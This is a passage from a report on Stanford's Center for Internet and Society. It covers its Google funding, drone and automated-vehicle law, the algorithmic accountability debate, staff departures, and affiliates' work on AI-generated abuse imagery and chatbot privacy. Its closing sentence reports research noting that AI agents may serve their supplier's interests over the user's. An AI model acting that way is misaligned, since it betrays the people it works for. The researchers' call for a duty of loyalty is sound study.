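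The denials are convincing on the main point. In its application, the center had a reason to stress that the settlement money would not replace Google's ordinary gifts, which probably explains the odd sentence. But ProPublica's reporters quoted that sentence accurately, and the center was responsible for the confusion.

### Settlement money and paid scholarship

In 2012 Fortune had already suggested that Google and Facebook were using privacy settlements to send money to groups that took their side on copyright. Granick, who called the center a "fair weather friend to companies", answered that it sided with users, so it often agreed with the companies on copyright and opposed them on privacy.

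Theodore Frank, a lawyer who campaigns against abuses of class actions, and his colleague Melissa Holyoak objected in court to the search-terms settlement. They argued that Google already gave money to most of the recipients, so it could present its usual donations as a penalty while the users got nothing. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *In re Google Referrer Header Privacy Litigation* (2017). It noted that dividing the money among 129 million people would have given each about four cents, and that the recipients had disclosed their Google funding. It also noted that some recipients had challenged Google, and cited the Safari study.

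The Supreme Court set that decision aside in March 2019 without ruling on cy pres awards, and told the lower courts to reconsider whether the users had a right to sue. *$23 Million Google Referrer Header Privacy Suit Settlement Gets Final OK* (Mealey's, 2023) reports that the parties then negotiated a new $23 million settlement, this time with payments to users. People who filed claims told the website Top Class Actions that they got about $7.70 each. Frank was therefore right that Google could pay users directly, although this worked only because most users never filed a claim.

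In July 2017, the Google Transparency Project made a broader complaint. Its *Google Academics Inc* listed 329 papers on policy questions by authors with direct or indirect Google funding, and found that 216 of them did not acknowledge the funding. The list included van Schewick's work because Google funded the center. Stanford objected that although Google had given the center $2 million, none of the center's money paid for her research. The project refused to remove her, answering in the Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc. Update* that "money is fungible" because a gift to one part of a university frees up money for another. It did remove Annemarie Bridy, an affiliate scholar whom the center did not pay.

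Google's *Responding to the “Campaign for Accountability” report on academic research* says that many of the listed academics had criticized the company. Fortune (2017) reported that the project's parent organization also took money from Google's rival Oracle. That funding doesn't make the project's point about budgets wrong, but the point is weak evidence against van Schewick, who had begun arguing for an open network in her doctoral research in Berlin.

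### Did the money change the work?

There is little sign that Google bought favorable conclusions. Mayer and McDonald did work that threatened its advertising business, and the center promoted McDonald four months after the Safari fine. Google also kept giving, and its latest listed gift came six years after the fine.

Influence over the choice of subjects or staff would be much harder to detect, because nobody records the studies that researchers decide not to propose. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told The Intercept in 2016 that he worried constantly about what corporate money does to scholarship. The center may have hired Keller because it already agreed with her, because few people knew the subject as well, or because a Google lawyer was an easy choice for an organization with Google money, and the appointment alone can't show which. Yearly funding amounts would help, but the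 center has not published them. A comparison with a similar center that took nothing from Google would also help.

The money clearly did limit the work in one respect, though. The center had started with lawsuits, but its funding page, as The Intercept quoted it in 2016, said that it "avoids litigation if it involves Google". The center adopted this policy to prevent conflicts of interest, and the policy also covered cases in which the center agreed with Google. The same page ruled out corporate funding for network neutrality work. Neither policy is on the current page.

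## How did robots, automated driving and AI enter its work, and who does that work now?

The carmakers' gifts came soon after the center started working on robots and self-driving cars. Ryan Calo, who brought in both subjects, had joined as a research fellow after practicing law in Washington, D.C., and at first worked mainly on privacy. Calo wrote in *Computers Freedom Privacy... And Robotics* that "robots entered the mix" at the 2010 Computers, Freedom and Privacy, a long-running conference on digital rights. His panel there included the philosopher Patrick Lin, who is now one of the center's affiliates.

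By 2011 Calo was director of privacy and robotics. He had set up a project on the law of autonomous driving and chaired the American Bar Association's committee on robotics and artificial intelligence, according to a newspaper profile he reposted in *Robots on the Rise*. He expected robots to change daily life as much as the personal computer and the internet had.

### Calo's argument about drones

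Calo connected his two subjects in *The Drone as Privacy Catalyst* (2011), a short essay for the Stanford Law Review's website. He began with the 1890 article in which Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a legal right to privacy. Their readers could picture the harm, as when a photographer with one of the new instant cameras hid in the bushes at a society wedding and the bridal party saw the result in the newspaper.

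Most modern privacy violations are hard to picture. For example, one advertiser merges with another and they share email lists, or a shopper buys something organic and a data seller marks her as a likely Democrat. Calo thought this helped explain why American privacy law had stalled. Courts could not agree on what the damage was worth, and legislators mostly reacted to individual scandals. Congress protected video rental records, for instance, because journalists obtained a list of the films a Supreme Court nominee had rented.

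He argued that drones would give people a concrete image of surveillance, and that privacy law would do little to stop them. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1986 that police could fly over a suspect's backyard without a warrant, and three years later it accepted evidence that an officer in a helicopter had seen through gaps in a greenhouse roof. A drone might get less scrutiny than a pilot, because several courts and scholars held that nobody's privacy is violated until a human looks. A drone could scan for the heat or chemicals of drug production and alert an officer only when it found them.

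Only aviation rules kept drones out of American skies in 2011, and Calo expected the government to relax them. People would then see drones overhead and feel watched, whatever anyone did with the footage. He hoped the backlash would be directed at the legal doctrines that allowed the surveillance, as well as at the drones. There might be no backlash if the government used only drones that people can't see from the ground, but he thought this would take more coordination than was likely.

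A backlash followed, but it was narrower than Calo had hoped. In March 2013 he wrote, in a post that the privacy blogger Dissent (2013) reposted in *Calo*, that drones had "captured the public imagination" and that lawmakers had an opening to act. More than a dozen states went on to require a warrant for most police use of drones. But the Supreme Court has not overturned its rulings from the 1980s. In its most important surveillance decision since then, in 2018, it held that police usually need a warrant for a phone's location history, the kind of invisible record that Calo thought too hard to picture. The state drone laws also fit the pattern he had complained about, in which legislators write a rule for one technology after a scare.

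Calo left for the University of Washington in 2012. The center replaced him with Aleecia McDonald, whose title was director of privacy and no longer included robotics.

### Smith on whether automated cars are legal

The driving project lasted a little longer. Bryant Walker Smith led it while holding a joint post with Stanford's automotive researchers. A New York Times op-ed had declared driverless cars "illegal in all 50 states", and Wikipedia had a similar claim. Smith examined the claim in a 2012 working paper of about 100 pages, which he revised as *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States* (Smith, 2014).

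He started from the principle that anything the law does not prohibit is allowed, so a new invention needs no permission. He then searched an international treaty, federal regulations and the vehicle codes of all fifty states for any rule that forbids a computer from steering, braking and accelerating without real-time human input.

The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic was one of the more serious obstacles to automated driving. It requires every vehicle to have a driver who is "at all times ... able to control" it, and no state can repeal it because it counts as federal law. After the Second World War, thousands of Americans shipped their cars to Europe, where they met unfamiliar road customs. The United States and other countries agreed to the treaty to harmonize the rules.

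Smith thought that a car probably meets this requirement if a human can intervene. In a blog post with the same title, Smith went much further, arguing that even a car with nobody behind the wheel would probably comply if it drove at least as safely and lawfully as a person. This reading treats "control" as a matter of how the car behaves, although the requirement's wording more naturally describes what a driver can do.

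Federal safety standards were less of a problem. Manufacturers must certify that new vehicles meet them, but Smith found that they did not generally prohibit or single out automated cars, except perhaps for one rule on emergency flashers.

State codes did not forbid automated driving either, but they were written for licensed drivers using human judgment. New York required drivers to keep one hand on the wheel but did not require them to steer with it. The District of Columbia required a driver's "full time and attention". Rules on following distance could prevent trucks from driving close together in automated convoys. It was also unclear how rules requiring "reasonable" or "prudent" driving would apply when an engineer had made the relevant decisions years earlier.

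The laws that Nevada, Florida and California passed on automated cars therefore mostly regulated something that was already legal, although the press had reported that they legalized it. Nevada required both the car and its operator to register, while neighboring Arizona, where a similar bill had failed, required neither to do so.

Smith wrote "probably" because a court might read the treaty or a state code more strictly than he did. He left open what the person in the car has to do, how safe the car must be, and who pays after a crash.

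Later events have mostly supported Smith on legality. Arizona, which had few rules, became a main testing site for the cars, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public there in 2020. In 2016 the federal road safety agency told Google that it would treat a self-driving system as the car's "driver" under its standards, but it also said that the braking standard required a foot pedal, so a car without one still needed an exemption or a new rule. Smith's reading worked best for ordinary cars with added software. The agency began to adapt its standards to cars without manual controls in 2022. That July an amendment to the 1968 Vienna Convention, a similar treaty that does not bind the United States, let an automated system satisfy the requirement for a driver if national law allows it.

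Responsibility for what automated cars do has been harder to settle. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the woman behind the wheel, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. In California, police have been able since July 2026 to send the manufacturer a notice when a car with no driver breaks a traffic rule.

Smith moved to the University of South Carolina, and the center does not seem to have found a successor. According to Stanford CIS, he helped write the widely used levels of driving automation and drafted a model law for the states. Under the model law, a company vouches for the automated system and becomes its legal driver. His article on regulating robotaxis is forthcoming.

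### Citron, Tene and Polonetsky on algorithms

The center's affiliates, not its staff, took up algorithmic accountability, the idea that whoever uses an automated decision system should explain it, correct it and answer for any harm it causes.

Danielle Citron, who now teaches at the University of Virginia, made an early case for due process in automated government decisions in *Technological Due Process* (2008). When the government takes something from a person, such as welfare benefits, it has to tell them why and give them a chance to object. Citron argued that agencies were failing to do this when they let software decide. In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system, so the software was effectively applying law that no legislature had passed. She wanted such systems to record the facts and rules behind each decision, and she wanted officials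 at hearings to explain why they relied on the computer.

In *The Scored Society* (2014), Citron and the law professor Frank Pasquale extended the argument to private companies that score people for credit and other purposes. They cited a study of about 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between credit bureaus. A person might pay more for a loan because of which bureau the lender used. Citron and Pasquale proposed letting people see and dispute their data and test how a change, such as a missed payment, would affect their score. They also proposed that regulators check the scoring systems for bias.

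Omer Tene, also an affiliate scholar, disagreed with much of this approach. In *Taming the Golem* (2017), Tene and Jules Polonetsky objected to treating every algorithm as a "black box" that is bound to be biased. Tene then worked for a professional association of privacy specialists, and Polonetsky headed the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that technology companies help fund.

Tene and Polonetsky distinguished policy-neutral algorithms, which a company leaves alone, from policy-directed ones, which it designs to promote an agenda. A policy-neutral algorithm can still produce unfair results, because people wrote it and trained it on data about an unequal society. For example, Amazon chose where to offer same-day delivery based on logistics and expected demand, and this left out low-income neighborhoods. Tene and Polonetsky regarded Amazon's later decision to extend the service there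 as a deliberate policy to promote equality.

Tene and Polonetsky argued that a company owes the public an explanation mainly when it steers the results. They cited the anger at Facebook in 2016. Users had assumed that software filled the "Trending Topics" box, and many objected when they read that human editors were allegedly suppressing conservative news, which Facebook denied. Tene and Polonetsky thought a search engine that removes opposing views should also disclose it, but should not have to publish its code. They did not think companies should have to correct every inequality in their results. They feared that, without an agreed theory of discrimination beyond areas such as credit, jobs and housing, quiet corrections would hide social problems that the public ought to see.

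The two sides disagree about whether intention matters. Someone who can't get a loan because of a wrong score is harmed whether or not anybody meant it, and Citron's remedies would help them find the error. Disclosing the lender's agenda wouldn't, because the lender may not have one. Tene and Polonetsky are right that people react differently to deliberate manipulation, but the Amazon case also weakens their distinction, because someone at Amazon set a policy by deciding that the system should consider demand and ignore fairness.

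*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), which non-residential fellow Harlan Yu co-wrote and Tene and Polonetsky quote, took a more technical approach. It proposed that a company or agency commit in advance to its decision rule in encrypted form, then prove mathematically that it had applied the same rule to everyone, without revealing the rule. This could catch an official who makes secret exceptions, but it would not by itself ensure that the rule was fair.

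### The departures of 2020

Three of the center's program heads left in 2020, all for other parts of Stanford.

| Person | Job at the center | Next post | Employer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daphne Keller | Director of intermediary liability, 2015–2020 | Program on Platform Regulation, Cyber Policy Center | Program in Law, Science and Technology, Stanford Law School |
| Jennifer King | Director of consumer privacy, 2018–2020 | HAI | HAI |
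| Riana Pfefferkorn | Associate director of surveillance and cybersecurity, until November 2020 | Stanford Internet Observatory | HAI, since July 2024 |

Keller continued to work on platform regulation after leaving the center. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Announcing the New Program on Platform Regulation* lists the Knight Foundation, the Charles Koch Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and Microsoft as her supporters. Knight and Microsoft had also given to the center. They may have supported the new program because of Keller, though both are large donors that support many groups. She has since moved again, and Stanford Law School's *Daphne Keller* lists her as director of platform regulation in the program that includes the center, though she no longer works for the center itself.

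The center now lists Albert Gidari, formerly its consulting director of privacy, as a non-residential fellow. It does not say when or why his directorship ended.

The three specialists may have left the center because Stanford opened HAI, the Internet Observatory and the Cyber Policy Center in 2019, which gave people on short, grant-dependent contracts other places to work at the university. None of the three has publicly given this reason, but it seems more likely than a quarrel, of which there is no sign. When Pfefferkorn left, she wrote of "five wonderful years" and kept the right to post on the center's blog.

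The center lost some AI research through these moves. Pfefferkorn says she began working on AI in 2018, when she was still on the center's staff, and lists fake video in court among her subjects. Her 2020 article *"Deepfakes" in the Courtroom* argued that courts had long experience with forged evidence and could handle deepfakes under the existing rules, but that jurors might start to distrust genuine videos and disputes over them might become more expensive.

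### Staff and affiliates in 2026

Only van Schewick and the associate director, Elaine Adolfo, are still on the center's staff. The center has 60 affiliates, but the Stanford CIS page shows no program director or residential fellow for AI or any other subject.

Many affiliates now write about AI, but for other employers. Calo testified to a Senate committee in July 2024 as a University of Washington professor, saying that the country needs a comprehensive privacy law with rules for companies that build and use AI. His Stanford CIS profile, *Ryan Calo*, still lists the 2011 drone essay and a call for papers for an April 2012 conference under "Recent articles". Keller criticized the NO FAKES bill, which would let people sue over unauthorized AI copies of their voice or appearance, in a Stanford working paper in August 2025. The affiliate Tom Rubin has worked as OpenAI's head of intellectual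 property and content.

Stanford CIS also files press coverage of such work under "Artificial Intelligence", including a news story that quotes Pfefferkorn as a policy fellow at HAI.

### Pfefferkorn on AI-generated abuse images

Pfefferkorn's posts on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) made with AI contain the most detailed recent AI work on the center's site. In *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, written while she was still at the Internet Observatory, Pfefferkorn (2024) concluded that the Constitution protects some of these images as speech but not others, including faked sexual images of real teenage girls. She warned that platforms would report all of them anyway and overload a national reporting system that already received more than 30 million reports a year.

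The legal difference comes from several Supreme Court cases. The government may punish people for possessing abuse images of real children, even at home. But in 2002 the Court struck down a ban on images that involve no real child, and since 1969 it has protected the possession of obscene material at home.

A federal appeals court applied these rulings to AI in August 2026. The defendant had allegedly used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make realistic images of children who do not exist, as Judge Lee (2026) explained in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*. The court unanimously held that the First Amendment protects possessing such images at home, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally*. The appeal concerned only the possession charge. The trial judge had already refused to dismiss the charges of producing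 the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor.

Widely quoted figures gave the wrong impression of how common such images are. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the reporting system, received 485,000 reports marked "Generative AI" in the first half of 2025, up from 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon filed 380,000 of the 2025 reports. The New York Times described a flood of AI-generated images, and the press release for a Senate bill cited its article.

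Pfefferkorn had reason to doubt the figures. She and her colleagues had interviewed people at AI companies, other online services and NCMEC for a study published in May 2025, and found that companies ticked the "Generative AI" box for different reasons. In January 2026, Bloomberg found that none of Amazon's reports involved AI-generated images. Amazon had been scanning its model training data for matches with known abuse images of real children, and had set the scan so loosely that many matches were false.

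Pfefferkorn pointed out in an open letter, *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (2026), that at least 78% of the reports had nothing to do with AI-generated images, and called for a question on the reporting form about what part AI played. NCMEC answered that it was already modernizing the system, but that companies decide how much to disclose. Amazon had not included the files it was reporting.

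Pfefferkorn's correction of the numbers is convincing, but she also concluded, correctly, that reports of AI-generated images are "very low-volume" and called this good news. There may still be many such images, because when someone runs an open model on their own computer, no company is watching that could file a report. Pfefferkorn herself has said that open-source tools make it hard for authorities to crack down.

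*Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), written for HAI, deals with students who make fake nude images of classmates. Pfefferkorn recommended that states favor changing these students' behavior over punishing them, and that states clarify whether teachers must report the incidents.

### King on chatbots and privacy

King has also done her recent research at HAI. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King and colleagues read the privacy policies of six American AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All six appeared to use people's chats to train their models by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The study relied on published policies, so it could not establish what the companies did with the data in practice. King testified about chatbots and privacy to a House subcommittee in November 2025.

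Her 2026 work covers more of the AI industry. According to Stanford HAI's page *Jennifer King*, she and Tiffany Saade published a brief in April on the privacy risks of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. In August she and two colleagues turned to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf but may also serve their supplier's interests. The three want the law to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that build and deploy agents.
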